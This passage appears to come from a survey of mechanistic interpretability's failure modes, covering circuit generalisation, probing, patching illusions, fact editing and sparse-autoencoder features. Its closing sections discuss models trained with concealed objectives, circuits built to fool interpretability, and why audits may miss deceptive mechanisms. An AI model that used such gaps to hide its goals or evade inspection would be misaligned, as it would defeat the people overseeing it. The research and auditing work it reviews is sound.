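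A circuit search on the familiar strings would find the counting mechanism but not the check. The circuit could be perfectly faithful on those strings, and repeating the search with other familiar strings would give the same result. Someone who relied on this circuit would predict that the network accepts every test string, but the network rejects about 55 per cent of them.

A completeness test might reveal the problem. If a researcher forced the counting mechanism to output equal counts every time, the remaining check would still classify 75 per cent of the familiar strings correctly, well above chance. This would show that the network contains a second source of information about the answer, but not how the network behaves on untested strings.

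### The indirect-object circuit on new sentences

Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small chooses between two names by detecting the repeated one and steering attention away from it. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this account on texts that repeat both names, including some where one name appears three times and the other twice. In one text, where each name appears twice, John and Mary go to a store, Mary is happy, and the model has to say who John gave a drink to. The account gives no basis for choosing between the names, but GPT-2 small still gave Mary about 89 per cent of the probability it assigned to the two.

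They ran the original circuit on these sentences, replacing everything outside it with averages. They then used path patching to search for a new circuit on each type of sentence. The table gives the logit differences.

| Sentences | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit | Edges in new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated name | 3.48 | 3.12 | (same as original) | 110 |
| Both names repeated | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 | 120 |
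| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 130 |

The original circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to their testing method. The circuit connects the heads that detect repetition only to the second "John", because no other name is repeated in the original sentences. The test replaces every other path with averages, so these heads receive no information about the second "Mary", and the circuit always suppresses John. In the full model, the repetition-detecting heads receive information about both repetitions, and one of the heads that suppress names divides its attention about equally between them.

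The two new circuits contained the same 26 heads as the original, with ten extra edges for each extra mention of Mary. They shared 92 and 85 per cent of their edges with the original and reproduced a little over three-quarters of the model's logit difference. One previous-token head mostly attended to whichever name came first, and the model did better when that name was Mary. This head may therefore help the model choose between the names.

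In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found failures without changing the type of sentence. They used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far the circuit's probabilities for all possible next words were from the model's. They ablated the rest of the network by replacing its activations with those from another sentence. They paired 1,000 sentences with 1,000 replacements, for a million pairs in total.

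When the replacement sentence mentioned the same place and object as the original, the average divergence was 0.59 and the largest was 8.83. In the worst case, the sentence described Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and Jacob then giving someone a necklace. The model's top answer for the recipient was Stephen, while the circuit's was Jacob. When the replacement could be any sentence from the set, the average rose to 5.15 and the largest to 14.64, and in the worst cases the circuit usually continued with "them". A circuit for choosing a later year had a largest divergence of only 0.60 with matched replacements, and its top answers were acceptable even in the ten worst cases.

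The indirect-object sentences on which the circuit did worst often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. Romance can't fully explain the failures, though, because a basketball appeared in four of the ten worst pairs with unmatched replacements, as often as a kiss did. The data included only eight objects, so the circuit may also fail on others.

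With about 1,050 independent samples, their method also gives an upper bound on the divergence that holds, with 95 per cent confidence, for 99 per cent of inputs. The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples, and it does not limit the divergence on the worst 1 per cent.

### Why one test succeeded and the other failed

The two studies disagree mostly because they tested different claims. Nainani and colleagues found that the model uses the same heads on new sentences, mostly in the same roles, but they did so by searching for the circuit again, which allowed it to gain edges. The original circuit, left unchanged, failed their test too. In contrast, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso asked whether a fixed set of edges reproduces the model's output on each sentence.

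The scores also differ. A logit difference compares only two names, and Nainani and colleagues averaged it over 200 sentences of each type. A circuit that ranks "them" first but Mary above John would do well on logit difference and badly on KL divergence. Taking replacement activations from unmatched sentences also raised the average divergence almost ninefold. The circuit's explanation of how names compete seems to generalize better than its ability to reproduce the whole model's output.

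*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate indirect-object circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits cluster by prompt format, which suggests that a single circuit for the task may be a mixture of them.

One response is to state which inputs an explanation covers. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers. In the middle layers, no single account of which numbers the model had already added was accurate for every input. They combined several accounts, assigned each input they could explain to one of them, and left the rest unexplained. The more faithful they required the explanation to be, the fewer inputs it covered. The assignment still has to be checked on new kinds of input.

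### Predicting errors and building illusions

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used known mechanisms to predict whether a model's answer to a new prompt would be right. For the indirect-object task, the relevant variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. Their most successful method works as follows:

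1. Find a subspace of the residual stream that carries the variable, by checking that swapping its contents between two prompts changes the answer as expected.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and copy the contents of this subspace into runs on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. If the familiar prompts now give the answers that the copied value implies, predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

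Changing the language of the names reduced the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this task from 98 to 83 per cent. The method distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.77 for the model's confidence and 0.61 for a probe (a simple classifier) trained on the activations at the last token. The method gave the best predictions on eight of ten such changes across five tasks, but did less well where researchers knew little about the mechanism. On familiar multiple-choice exam questions, it scored slightly below the model's confidence.

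Some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model can represent both names correctly and still go wrong at a later step. The method also needs the model's activations on the new prompt, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't forecast behaviour on a prompt nobody has run. Li and colleagues used heads to make their forecasts from familiar strings alone.

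A detailed mechanism can also suggest inputs that will break a behaviour. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model keeps a running count of the characters in the line, and certain attention heads compare it with the line width. The researchers confirmed the role of the count by replacing it with the average activation for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line. They then constructed "visual illusions", sequences of characters that divert particular attention heads and disrupt the model's tracking of its position in the line. Li and colleagues cite this as a failure that the researchers proposed after inspecting attention patterns. Tests on ordinary text would probably not have revealed it.

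The team could create the illusions because it knew what the heads respond to. A description of a representation's shape is less reliable outside the range that researchers measured. Gurnee and colleagues built their main dataset from lines of 15 to 150 characters, in which the count follows a curve resembling a helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to the character counts in a language model. The helix explained 69 per cent of the variance for counts of 20 to 150, but only 18 per cent when the range extended to 300. The poor fit does not show that the model stops counting, but extending the helix to longer lines would have misplaced the activations.

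### Stable circuits as a sign of generalisation

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes using consistency itself as evidence. If a model uses a different mechanism for each length of input, its limited capacity means that it must eventually meet a length it can't handle. Sun therefore gives every edge a score for how much its ablation harms performance, and compares the rankings of edges between versions of a task:

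stability = average of ρ(ranking of edges on subtask s, ranking of edges on subtask s′)

where ρ is the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. If a task can be divided into subtasks in several ways, the division with the lowest average counts.

Sun tested Gemma 2 2B on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, with one subtask for each of the 64 pairs of lengths. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed roughly five groups, and problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number. A model that had fully learned that a + b equals b + a would not need to treat them differently. Gemma's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, and was generally higher when the longer number came first. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one group, so the number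 of mechanisms the model appears to have depends on the threshold.

These results connect differences in circuits to differences in accuracy, but Sun measured both on the same 64 subtasks. The results are therefore weaker evidence about unseen inputs than Li and colleagues' results on held-out networks. Different edge rankings can also describe the same computation, as they did for the Pythia copying circuits. A stable mechanism can also be the wrong one. For example, a network that counts brackets applies the same rule to every string and fails on every test string.

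### Causes and signals

A structure causes a behaviour if changing the structure changes the behaviour. It signals the behaviour if the two tend to occur together, for instance because the same training produces both. The sign-matching heads signalled the nesting rule while opposing it. Which kind of evidence a researcher needs depends on the prediction:

| Prediction | Is a signal enough? | What else the prediction needs |
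|---|---|---|
| Which rule a newly trained network will follow | Yes | Many similar networks whose rules are already known |
| Whether an answer to a new prompt is right | Sometimes, but causal variables usually did better | The network's activations on that prompt |
| Which unusual input will break a behaviour | A signal can suggest candidates, but a cause is a better guide | Knowledge of what the mechanism responds to |
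| What removing or editing a component will do | No | The same intervention on the kind of input in question |

Signals are hard to use for large language models because a correlation across networks can't be measured in a single one, and developers don't train hundreds of comparable copies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be hard to extend to larger models for related reasons. With one model, a researcher usually has to rely on causes, and ablation on familiar inputs identifies only the causes that operate on those inputs. To make a claim about a new kind of input, the researcher would have to repeat the ablation on at least a sample of such inputs.

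## Inferences that failed, and the assumption that broke

Anyone who inferred the job of the sign-matching heads from the rule they predicted would have been wrong. Other kinds of evidence have also misled interpretability researchers, and we can usually tell which premise was false.

### Information that a network stores but does not use

A probe can read a property from a network's activations even when that property doesn't help with the network's task, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still distinguished past from present tense in these networks with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, compared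 with 50 per cent for guessing. They did about as well on networks trained on an equally large set that mixed the tenses.

Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors, probe accuracy fell to between 61 and 64 per cent, and again it hardly mattered whether tense was useful for the task. They also tried an artificial task on strings of letters, inserting the letter c at random into half of the strings. The letter had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect its presence with accuracy well above chance.

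In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict a property from the activations of BERT, an early language model. They deleted the directions the probe relied on, then repeated the process until no such classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, but deleting that information left BERT's word prediction accuracy at 94 per cent, the same as before. Deleting information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut word prediction accuracy to 62 per cent, while deleting as many random directions left it at 90. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the drop in word prediction accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.085), although six points can't establish much about a correlation.

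The deletion procedure was imprecise, removing 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space for grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on three of the properties. For two of them, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the targeted ones, so the original method could not show that BERT used the information. Two more precise methods, which delete about one direction per category, did show this. With one of them, word prediction accuracy fell from 94 to 87 per cent when broad parts of speech were deleted, while random deletions had almost no effect.

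Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. But the procedure's tendency to delete too much matters less for that result, since deleting too much without harming performance is good evidence that the later computation did not need the deleted information. This evidence covers only linearly readable information in BERT's final representations of visible words. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, deleting the information about phrase endings lowered its score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions.

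Probes can also find the wrong direction for a property that the network does use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why. For each independent direction in the activations, a linear probe assigns the weight

w = covariance with the property / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the property, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001, which is about what chance would produce in a sample of 100. Without regularisation, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe mostly reads noise. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1.

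Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B's knowledge of when people were born. They ran the model on one person, but replaced the value along the probe's direction with the value for another person. If the model used that direction, its answer should move towards the second person's decade. They also used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by training directly on the outcomes of such swaps. In the middle column of the table, 1 equals the error from always guessing the average year.

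| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the model's decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | not applicable | 13.7 |
| Probe without regularisation | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with regularisation | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The probe that decoded the year most accurately had no effect on the answer. Its accuracy is also inflated, because Emneby and colleagues measured it on the same 8,000 people they used to fit the probe.

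More flexible probes make false positives more likely. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) found that a nonlinear probe, but not a linear one, could decode a variable that a small arithmetic network did not need. Barez and colleagues add that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property being studied, such as word frequency instead of part of speech.

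The gap also appears in properties that matter for safety. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is processing a true statement. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Ablating features on both lists changed 13 to 27 per cent of answers, while ablating features that only the probe relied on changed 6 per cent. The difference narrowed to 12 against 8.5 per cent when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. This is one probe on one model, but it suggests that even a probe whose direction has a real causal effect can rely heavily on features the model barely uses.

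### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Intervention is the usual remedy for these problems, but it can mislead as well. Researchers often look for a direction in a layer along which copying a value from one run to another changes the output as intended, and conclude that the network keeps the variable there. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this conclusion can be false with a network that simply copies its input x:

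hidden values = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The hidden value h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₂ is zero on every input. Running the network on 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1). Copying in the value along the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run on 5 changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network stored its input along that direction. But the patch uses the difference in h₁ between the runs to make h₂ nonzero, which activates a pathway that no real input activates.

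Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which of two names the later heads should avoid, once in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that could not directly affect the next computation. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

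| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying every neuron of the MLP block did not shift the model towards the wrong name, but copying one direction within the block did. Such directions can exist in any MLP block of this model, because each block compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output.

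In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), some of the researchers who developed DAS rejected the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about distributed representations, and argue that the proposed test would also reject good explanations. For example, h₃ is clearly the faithful direction in the copying network, but they calculate that patching along only the part of it that can affect the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

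That calculation leaves the shortened vector at its reduced length. If one instead patches along the subspace it spans, as Makelov and colleagues describe, the output becomes 5. The misleading direction gives the same output, because its connected part also points along (0, 2, 1). So neither version of the test separates the two directions in this toy network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden coordinates makes the two directions swap roles. In GPT-2, the rotation would have to mix the MLP block's neurons with the residual stream.

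Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2 per cent of changed answers as finding nothing, since DAS reaches about 85 per cent in their own work. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components usually share a signal, and three components that each shift the logit difference by half would together change the answer. The first row of the table matters more than the choice of metric. If the MLP block normally carried the name's position, copying all its neurons should have transferred it. The patch therefore shows what the network can be made to do, but not how it normally does the task.

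Later researchers have accepted the problem and tried to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but influences behaviour under an intervention. Some hidden pathways are harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes real models and adds pathways that do nothing on the benchmark prompts, so that it is known in advance which interventions mislead, and scores detection methods against that record. It also cites a proof that a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm, so a successful alignment using such a map is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

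### Simplified models that diverge on new data

Researchers often study a simplified version of a network's activations, such as the few directions along which they vary most. This assumes that whatever the simplification discards does not matter. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on nested brackets and code completion, simplified them by dimensionality reduction and clustering, and compared each with its original. The simplified models matched the originals better on familiar data than on tests that required systematic generalisation.

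In some cases the original network generalised and the simplified version failed. In others the simplified version did better, and a researcher who trusted it would have concluded that the network followed a cleaner rule than it did. The published indirect-object circuit is misleading in the same way on sentences that repeat both names.

One cause of failed inferences is that how much a direction varies is not a reliable guide to whether the network needs it. In a small experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network restricted to its two highest-variance directions still detected an easy feature perfectly, but it stayed at chance on a hard one until at least four directions were kept. In Llama-2-7B, by contrast, the low-variance directions that an unregularised probe picked out were useless.

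Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that an explanation give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate values to match the network's at every layer. Explanatory faithfulness would expose some simplifications that happen to give the right outputs. But it too applies only to a stated distribution of inputs, so it would not have guaranteed a match on the new data.

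### Facts that can be edited where nobody found them

Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching to find where a model recalls a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and then changed the weights there to make it give a different answer. This suggests that the layer to edit is the one that holds the fact. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that edits also worked in layers where patching had not detected the fact. The strength of a layer's patching effect was almost no help in predicting how well an edit there would succeed.

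Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. The edit adds a matrix of rank one to a layer's weights:

W′ = W + a bᵀ

After the edit, the layer also writes a whenever its input resembles b. If b matches inputs about the Eiffel Tower and a makes later layers produce "Rome", the model will output "Rome" whether or not the layer ever stored the old fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to this kind of edit, and that such edits can work through a dormant pathway. They also cite findings that editing one fact often leaves the facts that should follow from it unchanged, which is expected if the edit overrides one answer without changing the rest of the model's knowledge.

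These results refute the assumption that the place where a network stores information is the best place to change its behaviour, but they do not show that the original localisation was wrong. Localisation may still help if it identifies the mechanism and not just a layer that affects the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) reports that edits confined to the components that look up facts were more robust to reworded questions and resisted attempts to retrain the model to give the old answer.

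### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Many researchers assumed that the features found by sparse autoencoders are the units in which a network computes. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by comparing autoencoders of different sizes and by training a second autoencoder on the features of the first. Larger autoencoders found some features that smaller ones had missed, but their other features were only finer versions of those the smaller ones had found. The second autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany". Hu and colleagues cite this result as evidence that features do not uniquely describe a network's activity.

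Suppose a network's activations represent red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, each as a colour direction plus a shape direction. An autoencoder can learn four features, one for each colour and shape, with two active on each input. It can also learn one feature for each coloured shape, with only one active on each input. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations exactly, so choosing the one with fewer active features selects the second, even if the network's later layers read colour and shape separately.

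The choice of dictionary affects claims about unexamined structure. A researcher who uses the second dictionary finds no feature for "red" and might conclude that the network has no such concept. Hu and colleagues also report a 2026 finding that individual features can change between independently trained autoencoders while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same. If that holds generally, predictions about subspaces are safer than predictions about features, and the uniqueness assumption fails only for individual features.

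### No harmful mechanism found

For safety, the most important inference from a partial examination is often negative: researchers looked for a harmful mechanism, found none, and concluded that the model has none. Random sampling shows how much examination this would take. Suppose researchers check 3,000 neurons drawn at random from 300,000 and none has the worrying property. If a share p of all neurons has it, then

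chance of finding none = (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent, so with 95 per cent confidence, up to about 300 neurons may still have the property.

The bound assumes that the test detects every affected neuron. If it detects only half of them, the figure doubles to 600. The bound also doesn't rule out small mechanisms. If ten neurons carry out a harmful behaviour, a sample of 3,000 misses all of them about 90 per cent of the time. Researchers would have to examine about 78,000 neurons to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and finding one would not reveal what the ten do together.

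Even this bound does not apply to circuits, because researchers do not sample a circuit's components at random. They select them for their effect on a chosen behaviour with chosen prompts. A mechanism that does something else, or is idle on those prompts, is less likely to be selected than in a random draw, by an unknown amount. The bracket networks' first-bracket check, for example, would never be included in a circuit found on familiar strings. Backups that act only after damage are missed for a similar reason. A deliberately hidden mechanism might also be missed. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work in which researchers built a circuit into a trained model to fool interpretability methods.

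It is easier to defend a claim that a network lacks information than a claim that it lacks a mechanism. If a layer contains nothing about a property, later layers cannot get it from that layer, so Ravichander and colleagues think a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. But a linear probe may miss information stored in a nonlinear form. Flexible probes are better for ruling out a property, because a false negative could be dangerous, while the false positives they produce can be checked with a follow-up experiment.

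Researchers can plant a known problem in a model to measure how often an examination would miss one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the successful ones could search the training data as well as the activations. Their success with one planted objective doesn't establish a detection rate for problems that arise on their own.

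### How much weight to give an internal examination

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei set a more ambitious target of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compares this kind of examination to a medical scan, used alongside other methods. A test that met this target could still miss some problems.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and helped describe the dormant pathways, responded to this hope in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that the tools produce errors and leave parts of a network unexplained, and that researchers have no good way to know whether they have missed something. He still favours interpretability as one safeguard among several. In March 2025 his team had reported that features from sparse autoencoders were worse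 than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and had made work on such features a lower priority.

The two largely agree on whether to use the methods but disagree about how reliable they can become. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the whole programme assumes people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn, a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. If the conjecture is false for even part of a network, a search that finds only harmless, intelligible mechanisms may have missed that part.

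People who disagree about these methods also have different uses in mind. A probe used as an alarm only has to correlate with the danger, even if it reads features the model does not use, and people can check whether an alarm is false. Certifying that a model is safe requires a method that catches every relevant mechanism on every relevant input, and none of the methods above has been shown to do this. A defensible report would therefore list what the researchers looked for, which inputs they used, and how often the same procedure found planted examples.

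| Inference | Evidence against it | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read a property, so the network uses it | Elazar and colleagues deleted phrase boundaries without harming word prediction | Later layers use whatever a probe can decode |
| Patching a direction changes the answer, so the network keeps the variable there | Makelov and colleagues patched the whole MLP block and the answer did not change | The patch uses only pathways that are active in normal runs |
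| A simplified model matches the network on familiar data, so it follows the same rule | Friedman and colleagues found that the two diverged on generalisation tests | What the simplification discards is unimportant on all inputs |
| Patching locates a fact in a layer, so that is the layer to edit | Hase and colleagues found that edits worked elsewhere too | The place that stores information is the best place to change behaviour |
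| An autoencoder finds a set of features, so these are the network's own units | Leask and colleagues split features into smaller ones | Only one decomposition fits the activations |
| Researchers found no harmful mechanism, so the model has none | Hidden pathways and the bracket networks' first-bracket check are inactive or irrelevant on familiar inputs | The examined part is representative, and the method would recognise the mechanism |
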